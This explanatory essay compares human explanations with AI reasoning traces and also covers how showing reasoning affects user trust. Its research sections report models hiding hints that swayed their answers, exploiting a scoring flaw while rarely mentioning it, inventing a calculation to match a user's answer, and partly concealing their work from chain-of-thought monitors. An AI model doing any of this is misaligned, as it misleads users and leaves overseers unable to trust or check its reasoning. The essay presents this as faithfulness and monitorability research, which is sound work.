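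In November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic provided raw traces through its API, the interface that other companies use to build software on its models. OpenAI, and Anthropic with its newer models, returned a summary only if the app's developer asked for one. The company that built an app therefore also affects what its users see.

A summary may contain very little reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary calls the answer "a well-known fact" and is otherwise mostly about how brief and charming the reply should be. That is close to a placebic explanation. Readers don't need evidence for an answer this familiar, but a similar summary for a harder question would not help them check the answer.

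Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often write progress notes. In Anthropic's example, a coding agent reports that a program never renews an expired login token and says that it will fix this next. Anthropic distinguishes these notes from reasoning because the model writes them for the person watching, although that person sees a summary rather than the note itself. OpenAI labels similar messages "commentary" to separate them from the final answer.

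Some chatbots display a statement of their aims under the heading "thinking". In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) give the example "I aim to be supportive and non-judgemental" and distinguish such statements from reasoning traces. A user may find such a statement reassuring, but it is not evidence that the advice is correct.

A post-hoc explanation usually appears when the user asks for one, as the patient did after the chatbot recommended paracetamol. The model may no longer have its trace by then. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive their reasoning from earlier turns, so they have to reconstruct an explanation from the visible messages. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and most of the recent Claude models do receive their earlier reasoning by default. They could therefore give a more faithful explanation, though nothing guarantees that they will.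 Several of the newest Claude models may also refuse a user's request to set out their internal reasoning in the answer.

### Why OpenAI hid the trace

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users from the start and showed them summaries instead. Its main reason was to keep the traces useful for monitoring. It hoped one day to check them for signs that a model was manipulating the user, and it would be less likely to find such signs if training had taught the model to write agreeable traces. So it said it could not train the model's traces to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences. But it did not want users to see traces that broke those policies, so it hid them all. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. It admitted that hiding traces had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

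The need for monitoring is a good reason not to polish traces, but it doesn't require hiding them. OpenAI could have shown unpolished traces with a warning, much as Anthropic did five months later. Hiding traces does remove the temptation to train the model to write more pleasant ones, which a company might do if customers complained about them. OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring would work only if the traces were faithful and legible.

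In the same announcement, OpenAI says that it taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, and that building its policies into the chain of thought made the model safer. This seems to conflict with its refusal to train the chain of thought to comply with policy. Perhaps OpenAI taught the model to consider the rules but did not penalise chains of thought that broke them.

By early 2025, users could compare OpenAI's summaries with the thought process displayed by DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That February, OpenAI introduced fuller summaries for its o3-mini model. iClarified's *OpenAI Announces Updated 'Chain of Thought' for o3-mini* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that they would give users "more clarity and confidence" in the model's responses. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the model reviewed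 the raw trace, removed unsafe content and simplified complex ideas. It could also present the result in the user's own language. Some users complained that they still weren't getting the real trace.

Simplifying a trace should make it easier to follow, and probably more plausible. But a summary can be inaccurate about the trace, just as a trace can be inaccurate about what led to the answer. A reader who uses a summary to learn how the model reached its answer needs both to be accurate, and can't check the summary against the trace if the trace is hidden.

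OpenAI's later documents put more weight on safety and on protecting its models. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only summaries "for safety". OpenAI's guide of November 2026 mentions safeguards against distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs. Software built on OpenAI's models can save their reasoning in encrypted form and send it back later in the conversation. One of the safeguards is that OpenAI discards this saved reasoning in some cases, such as when the software switches to a less capable model.

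### Why Anthropic showed the trace and then stopped

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let users read its raw reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) lists trust as one benefit, since seeing the traces would make answers easier to understand and check. Researchers had also compared earlier models' reasoning with their answers, looking for contradictions that might reveal deception. Anthropic added that the traces were often fascinating, and that some of its mathematicians and physicists saw in them their own way of working through hard problems.

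The post also warned users that the traces might seem more detached and less personal than Claude's answers. Anthropic had not given them its usual character training, which shapes how Claude comes across, because it wanted to leave the model free to generate whatever helped it reach an answer. The detached tone came from leaving out this training, so it isn't evidence of impartiality. The same freedom meant the traces sometimes contained wrong or half-formed ideas, but a mistake partway through a trace doesn't mean the answer is wrong, since the model may have corrected it later.

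Anthropic had a more serious doubt about faithfulness, because its research suggested that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss". In another post, on whether reasoning models say what they think, Anthropic asked whether English words could convey every nuance of a neural network's decision. These doubts weaken the case for trust, though a reader can still check the argument in an incomplete trace. She can't safely use it to predict what Claude would do in a different case.

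Anthropic also worried that people might study the traces to find ways around Claude's safeguards. It thought it possible, though much more speculative, that models might hide some of their reasoning if they learned in training that it would be displayed. From the start, it encrypted potentially harmful parts of traces, such as those about dangerous weapons, and showed users a notice instead.

Anthropic called the visible traces a research preview, said it would reconsider them for later models, and soon did. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Mythos Preview left out the reasoning text unless the developer asked for a summary. By November 2026, omitting the text was the default for all the newest Claude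 models, and no setting returned the raw trace.

Anthropic now says that it uses summaries to prevent misuse, and that the main benefit of omitting the summaries is that the answer starts to appear sooner. A different model from the one that answered writes the summaries. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas, but users cannot check this.

How much a reader loses when reasoning is shortened or hidden depends on what the answer contains. In the greatest common divisor example, Claude's answer repeats the divisions, so the reader could check it without seeing any reasoning. She would lose more if a chatbot firmly recommended a painkiller after going back and forth between two drugs in its reasoning. Seeing it switch might have prompted her to ask a pharmacist, but both the summary and the answer could leave that out.

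## Do stated reasons report how the conclusion was reached, in people and in models?

A reader who sees a chatbot's whole reasoning trace may still not learn what determined its answer. People's explanations can have the same fault. The doctor in the earlier example knew that a software warning had prompted his advice, but he told his patient about her kidneys instead. Psychologists have found that people also misreport their reasons without knowing it, and computer scientists now use similar methods to test AI models.

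### Explaining a choice afterwards

In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it, but most people couldn't work this out. After several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords moving, and people then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. When he asked how they had got the idea, they said things like it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

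Just under a third of people mentioned the hint, and only after persistent questioning. Even they may have been guessing, because when Maier showed some people a useless hint (a weight twirling on a cord) before the real one, they all credited the useless one and denied that the real one had helped.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) drew on many studies to argue that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs, though nearly all could still remember them. They said instead that Tide was the best-known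 detergent, or that their mothers used it.

In another experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people who explain a choice often work out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than recalling how they made it. In one experiment, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said that it had increased the emotional impact. Students who read the version without the description predicted the same effect, so the first group's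 reports seem to have depended little on their own experience of reading the description.

If this is right, people can still explain themselves correctly when the true cause is obvious and plausible, because their guess will match it. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. But Nisbett and Wilson were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.

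Another limitation of the word-pair experiment is that some students may have been right when they cited their mothers as the reason for their answer. If the pairs raised the frequency of an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave it would have given it anyway. Critics also questioned the statistics in some of these studies, and a reanalysis of one found evidence that people did have some access to their reasons.

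### Explaining a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Sometimes the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 pairs, he secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

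People noticed the switch straight away in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would spot such a switch in a hypothetical experiment.

Most people then explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features found only in the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. This suggests that a listener could not have told the two apart by how convincing they sounded.

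The result extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas after shoppers had chosen between them, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

Johansson and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that invented reasons are the norm. They mention this as a radical reading of their results, on which we would need special grounds to believe anyone's account of a real choice. But a person holding the wrong photograph may sincerely describe what she likes about it now, and she may have had no definite reason for her first choice. Some people also gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as a smile when the woman in front of them looked solemn, so they had kept some memory of why they chose as they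 did.

### Reasons that depend on the audience

People sometimes hold on to a judgement even when they can't give a reason for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding. In 2000, they told 31 students a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it a secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, 20% of the students said this was acceptable. An interviewer then argued with the others, pointing out that nobody had come to harm, but the share rose only to 32%. Many of those who still objected said they could not explain why. Haidt concluded that moral judgements come mainly from quick feelings.

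In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had reasons but had stopped giving them. They held similar interviews with 28 students, 21 of whom objected to what the siblings did. At some point, 15 of the 21 agreed with the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 doubted the story's claim that nobody would suffer. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume the act was harmless.

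In a further study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they accepted that the act was harmless, believed that harmless acts were not wrong, and still objected. Only one student met this standard. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), a reply to this work, objects that endorsing a reason doesn't show that a judgement rests on it. The paper asks for better evidence, namely that people can state the reason themselves and apply it consistently in other situations.

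*Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, quotes a later finding by Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund that people were dumbfounded more often when they had another mental task to do, although their judgements didn't change. Stating a reason may therefore take effort that making the judgement doesn't. This fits either side's view of where the judgement came from, but it gives listeners another cause for caution, because a person who can't state a reason may still have one.

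In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that an expert's real reasons often depend on training and experience that outsiders lack. If outsiders demand an explanation they can understand, the expert may offer reasons she doesn't act on, or she may make only decisions she can justify to them and so use less of her expertise. Nguyen builds on O'Neill's warning that demands for transparency can encourage deception.

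Suppose an experienced nurse sees from a patient's colour and manner that he is getting worse. Her hospital requires a measurement before she can call a doctor at night, so she reports a slightly raised temperature. Her decision is sound, but a trainee who reads the record will learn to look for a raised temperature. If the hospital disciplines nurses who call without a measurement, she may wait next time until she has one.

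Nguyen acknowledges that transparency also exposes bias and corruption, so he doesn't recommend leaving experts without oversight. His argument explains why public reasons can differ from private ones but doesn't measure how often they do. It also applies only to people who know their real reasons or could act on them if nothing stopped them, whereas the people who chose stockings didn't know that position affected their choice.

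### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended asking people to say whatever comes to mind while they work on a problem, rather than asking for explanations afterwards. They argued that a person can then report the information she is attending to, because it is still in her short-term memory. Someone who chose stockings without attending to their position had no memory of position to report, so she could only infer her reasons when the interviewer asked for them.

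If the doctor had thought aloud at his computer, he would probably have mentioned the warning about ibuprofen when it appeared. When the patient later asked why he had given that advice, her question invited him to give a good argument, and he explained the physiology.

Ericsson and Simon cite experiments in which people's reports agreed almost perfectly with what they did. In Dulany and O'Connell's analysis, people stated a rule for sorting cards before placing each one, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another experiment, people gave reasons that were consistent with where they had put a card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than choosing a job or a treatment, and a reason can be consistent with an action without having caused it.

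Ericsson and Simon's model also predicts what people will leave out when they think aloud. People can't report steps that never reach their attention, such as those involved in recognising a face, and they report fewer steps once a task has become a habit. When a task is very demanding, they tend to stop talking. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

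Thinking aloud would be of little use as a record of people's thinking if it changed that thinking. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best compared people who thought aloud with people who did the same tasks in silence. They found practically no difference in performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence, much like the pupils who explained a biology text to themselves. Every kind of spoken report tended to slow people down.

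This meta-analysis shows that thinking aloud rarely affects how well people perform, but it doesn't show that what they say is accurate or complete. Someone could solve a problem as well aloud as in silence and still not mention the step that mattered. The results do support treating thinking aloud and explaining as different activities, because explaining changes the thinking it is supposed to report.

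A model generates its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace looks more like thinking aloud than like a later explanation. Readers might therefore expect the trace to be faithful, at least in what it includes.

### The hint test

Researchers have checked this expectation with a test that works much like the experiment with word pairs.

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example C.
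2. They ask it the same question again with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is [A]".
3. If the model now answers A, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the trace mentions the hint.

They then calculate:

disclosure rate = traces that mention the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, and 50 of the 200 reasoning traces for those answers mention the hint. The disclosure rate is 25%. This rate excludes the other 800 answers, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the model's traces are unfaithful. Models can also give different answers to the same question by chance, so researchers have to allow for some changes that the hint did not cause.

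Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, they showed the models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for a new question and to argue for it on other grounds. Cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations systematically omitted them. Neither model had been trained to reason at length before answering, so it was unclear whether the result would apply to later models that had.

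Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of those successors in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and a symbol marking the right answers in a set of examples. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about the research, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. One hint said that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, then gave the answer. Claude disclosed that hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%.

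Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so length is not a reliable sign of openness. Models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces.

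The rest of a trace can be true even if it leaves out a hint. For example, a professor's preference for option A might lead a model to look at A again and find an argument for it, which the trace then reports. If A is wrong, that argument has a flaw, and a reader who knows the subject might notice it. But without knowing about the professor, she would not realise that the model might have argued just as fluently for B if the professor had preferred B.

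More recent measurements give higher rates. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight reasoning models, reports that 69.7% or 82.6% of traces acknowledged the hint, depending on the grading method. A trace might note that the question cites a professor without saying whether that affected the answer, and one grader could count this as disclosure while another might not. The models and grading differed from those behind the earlier 25% figure, so the increase doesn't show that honesty tripled in a year. But other evidence also suggests that training models to reason makes them more open about hints. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than comparable models without that training, though it tested only hints that gave a user's opinion.

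A model may also mention a hint in its trace but leave it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in open-weight models. Many users now see only the answer, so they would miss the disclosure in the trace.

Users' questions seldom contain planted hints, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. The researchers asked models pairs of questions that could not both have the same answer, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini did so systematically on about 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

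The same Claude model did not mention most of the hints that changed its answers, but it very rarely contradicted itself on ordinary questions. These results are compatible because the disclosure rate covers only cases in which a hint changed the answer, while the second test covers all the question pairs, most of which may have given the model no reason to go wrong. The second test can also miss unfaithful reasoning that happens to be consistent.

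*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a broader criticism of such tests by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who say that the tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it used its stated method.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku whose parts were easier to interpret. They traced which parts contributed to an answer, then checked their account by suppressing or boosting the corresponding activity in the original model.

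In one example, Claude added 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimated the answer by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school. It said it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This justifies the answer, but it isn't how Claude did the sum. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and developed its own way of adding during training. Like the student's remark that Tide is the best-known detergent, Claude's explanation draws on general knowledge of why somebody might give that answer.

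Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example doesn't show that traces are unfaithful. Another of Lindsey's examples comes closer to showing this. The researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, and told it that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, but it had no way of calculating the cosine. The actual value is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3. The researchers found that Claude had worked backwards internally, dividing the user's 4 by 5 and presenting the result as the cosine.

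These cases are better evidence about a model's internal steps than any hint test, but there are few of them. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also described a stand-in for the model, which did not capture everything in the original.

### Traces without meaning

Levy and colleagues cite several experiments in which nonsensical traces did not lead to wrong answers, a result one might not expect if a model's answers depend on its trace. In one of these experiments, from 2025, Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small models to find routes through mazes. The training examples included the steps that a search program had taken to find each route. For some models, the researchers replaced these with steps from a different maze. These models still solved mazes about as well as the others, and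 sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues replaced the written reasoning steps with rows of dots. With suitable training, models used the dots to solve some problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. The dots contained no information, but each one gave the model another round of computation.

The experiments show that a right answer doesn't guarantee that the trace before it describes sound reasoning. Both used specially trained models on artificial problems, so they don't show that the readable traces of commercial models are as uninformative as a row of dots.

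Researchers can test whether an ordinary model depends on its trace by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models this way in 2023, cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and rewording the text. They found that the models relied heavily on their traces for some tasks and hardly at all for others. This test shows whether a model used its trace, whereas the hint test looks for things missing from the trace. A model can rely on its trace even when the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer.

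### When the model needs its trace

In the hint test, a model can use the hint without writing anything about it. *Reasoning for No Reason* makes this objection to the Anthropic study, since a model could just parrot the answer it had been given. This may also explain why Chen and colleagues found lower disclosure rates on harder questions, where the hint was still as easy to copy.

Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a problem is too long for a model to solve without writing intermediate results, at least some of the information that led to the answer must pass through its written reasoning. Someone monitoring that reasoning may therefore be able to spot a plan to do harm, provided the plan takes enough working out, even if the reasoning omits other influences.

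Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test in 2025 with more complicated clues. When a clue was too complex for the model to use without written steps, the trace nearly always showed the model working through it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly found that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when a task required written reasoning, although they could learn to hide some of it with considerable help.

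These results concern monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour from its trace. A trace can be monitorable without being entirely faithful. For example, it can show a model decoding a clue even if it then falsely attributes the answer to general knowledge. *Lie to Me* describes research in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because their traces omitted key factors. The same research found that monitorability differed sharply between model families.

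Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers build and train their models. Some experimental models do part of their reasoning in numbers that never become text. As models improve, they may also be able to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### How people and models compare

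The word-pair experiment and the hint test have similar designs, but the reasons come at different points.

| | Nisbett and Wilson's students | Models in the Anthropic study |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Memorised word pairs, such as "ocean-moon" | Hints in the question, such as a professor's opinion |
| Effect on answers | Average frequency of hinted answers rose from 10% to 20% | Model switched to the hinted answer |
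| When the reasons came | After the answer | Before the answer |
| How often they included the cue | Almost never without prompting | 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 39% (DeepSeek-R1) |

The table doesn't show that models are more candid than people. The students had learned the pairs earlier, for what looked like a separate task, and had no reason to connect them with detergents, whereas the models' prompts contained the hint.

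People and models both mostly give reasons that would sound sensible from anybody, which makes the reasons hard to fault just by reading them. People draw on shared ideas about why someone might prefer a detergent or a face, and models learn from text full of such explanations. For both, a record of the steps a task required is better evidence of how they reached a conclusion than an account of why one answer seemed best. People who stated a sorting rule nearly always followed it, and models that had to decode a clue nearly always showed the decoding.

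A model's trace can nevertheless help produce its answer in a way that human explanations don't. A student's remark about her mother's detergent came after her answer and couldn't have produced it. People thinking aloud speak while they work on a problem, but Fox and his colleagues found that they did just as well in silence, so the words probably didn't help them. A model that needs its trace may fail without it, though the mazes and the rows of dots show that the trace's effect need not depend on what its words mean to a reader.

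Researchers can also test models in ways they can't test people. They can ask a model the same question with and without a hint, and it will have no memory of the first attempt. They can change one line of its reasoning trace and have the model continue from there, or suppress part of its internal activity. Johansson and colleagues needed a card trick to catch individual people explaining choices they hadn't made, and even then they couldn't see how those people had chosen.

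Results about models go out of date much sooner than results about people. Choice blindness appeared with faces, jam and tea, and there is little reason to think people have become less prone to it since. But a developer can change how a model reasons, and how much of that reasoning it writes out, in the next round of training. A patient can probably still apply Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 findings to her doctor, but she may learn very little about the chatbot she uses today from the disclosure rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

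## Does seeing a model's reasoning make people trust it more?

People who read a chatbot's reasoning seldom know how faithful it is, so they have to judge it by how it reads. In the largest experiment on the subject, people who saw reasoning followed a model's advice slightly more often than people who saw none. Other experiments have measured trust with questionnaires or by asking people how likely an answer is to be right, and the results don't always agree.

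### Agreeing with a hiring assistant

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers online. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. Participants first studied ten past hiring decisions. Then, for each of 20 candidates, they decided whether to hire, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, and a formula known only to the researchers determined which decisions were correct.

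A third of the participants saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another third read one paragraph of reasoning before the recommendation, and the rest read three paragraphs. In one example, the model recommends rejecting a candidate because the company once turned down someone with the same experience and a much better education.

Participants then judged 20 more candidates with an extra score, for personality. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score, which carried more weight in the formula than either of the others. They had set up the task so that people would do worse than the AI when they lacked the personality score and better when they had it.

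| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the personality score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Reasoning raised agreement with the AI in every comparison, although the rise from 88.7% to 90.0% fell just short of statistical significance. The effects were small. Over 20 candidates, people who read three paragraphs agreed with the AI on 0.4 more candidates than people who read nothing, or 0.9 more when both groups had the personality score. The change looks bigger as a share of disagreements. Among people who had the personality score, those who saw no reasoning went against the AI in 22.7% of decisions, while those who read three paragraphs did so in 18.3%, about a fifth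 fewer.

Agreement is a measure of reliance, although Chen, Gao and Liang call the increase in agreement an increase in trust. They gave participants a trust questionnaire only before the task, to check that the three groups started out alike. Anyone who had already reached the same decision as the AI also counted as agreeing, which helps explain why the percentages are so high.

The researchers conclude that reasoning "crowds out" what people know for themselves. The higher agreement with the AI supports this, since the AI lacked the most important score. The smaller gains in accuracy are weaker evidence, because a gain also depends on where people started, and the researchers say that reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first 20 decisions, when it made sense to follow the AI. If one group improves from 60% to 78% and another from 62% to 78%, the second gains two points less, but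 both end up equally accurate.

The reasoning participants saw was also tidier than a raw trace. Gemini's trace was too long for them to read, so the researchers had a model rewrite it as three reasons for the decision, in the voice of someone working the problem out. For the one-paragraph version, they told the model not to give conclusions such as "difficult to decide". A trace that wavered between hiring and rejecting a candidate might have made people more cautious.

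Yaniv suggested that people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons. In the experiment, showing the reasons brought people only slightly closer to the advice, so missing reasons may be a small part of why people discount it. But agreement was already close to 90% in the first 20 decisions, which left little room for it to rise.

### "Thinking" that contains no argument

The hiring assistant gave reasons for its recommendations, but Cox and colleagues tested "thinking" text that gave none. Each of their 234 American participants told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them, and received one suggestion for each. Some participants first saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds, in which the chatbot promised either emotional support or expert guidance. The researchers used the same prompt to generate everyone's suggestions.

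One participant felt guilty about not spending enough time with their parents. In the panel, the chatbot promised "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies", then suggested setting aside time each week for calls or visits.

People who saw the promises of expertise gave the chatbot an average of 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 from people who saw no thinking. Promises of emotional support made the chatbot seem warmer, but its score of 65.4 for understanding and trust was not significantly higher than the score with no thinking. Neither kind of text significantly changed how competent people thought the chatbot was, which is surprising if they trusted it more because it promised expertise.

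Only one of the four questions behind the score is about trust, and the other three are about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. In the example above, the panel also showed a description of the problem as one of balancing relationships and managing guilt. Repeating a problem back to someone may alone make a chatbot seem understanding, so the score could rise even if trust did not.

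People in the comparison group saw no panel, and Cox and colleagues don't report making them wait for five seconds, so some of the difference may come from the pause. One participant said that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence", while another was irritated by how long it took. Others said the panel had led them to expect a more personal reply than they got, so raising people's expectations can make a thin answer more disappointing.

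### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

If people read reasoning critically, they should trust it less when it contains a mistake. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each person saw six answers, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. The flawed reasoning about Miami places the city in California but still concludes, correctly, that it isn't on the West Coast. The reasoning ended with a confident remark, a hesitant one or neither.

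| | Trust in the information (1 to 5) | Answers accepted | Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4.09 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 86% | 5.47 |
| Confident remark | 4.14 | 96% | 5.96 |
| No remark | 3.97 | 91% | 5.59 |
| Hesitant remark | 3.75 | 84% | 5.31 |

Participants did react to the mistakes, and several said they checked the steps and became wary when the reasoning contradicted the answer. But acceptance differed by 12 percentage points between confident and hesitant remarks, and by only 8 between sound and flawed reasoning. A single sentence that a developer could add to any answer therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as an error in the argument. The remarks were no guide to the argument's quality, because each appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning.

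Every participant either saw the reasoning or could open it by pressing a button. The experiment therefore can't show whether flawed reasoning is worse for trust than no reasoning, although Sun and colleagues say in their discussion that it is.

An earlier and larger study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), also found that people respond strongly to confident wording. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and they wrote the explanations after choosing their answers. In the experiment on wording, 179 people read explanations in which the model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. For all three models, people gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident.

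Paying attention to such wording makes sense if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. A model internally assigns each possible answer a probability that users don't normally see. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6.

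When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But knowing that a model is unsure doesn't tell a reader which answer is right, and people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

### Longer and shorter reasoning

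Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations in the same experiment. Some gave only the answer and how sure the model was, with a median of 9 words. Short explanations added a brief reason and had 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, while long ones had 64 to 115. People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with no reason, and most confident when the explanation was long.

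Long explanations made people more confident, but their confidence was no more accurate. On the same measure, their estimates scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they may have relied on an explanation's length because they couldn't judge its content. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right only 33% of the time.

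Chen, Gao and Liang, by contrast, found that three paragraphs of reasoning persuaded people no more than one. There are several possible explanations for the different results:

- The effect of length may level off. In the example that Chen, Gao and Liang print, the single paragraph has about 60 words and the three paragraphs have about 180. Their brief reasoning was therefore about as long as PaLM 2's long explanations, which had a median of 64 words.
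- People may notice length mainly by comparison. Each participant in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues saw all three lengths, but each hiring manager saw only one.
- An estimate of probability can pick up a slight change in confidence that is too small to change a decision about whether to hire someone.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing each person reasoning of only one length, between 10 and 200 words, and recording both estimates and decisions.

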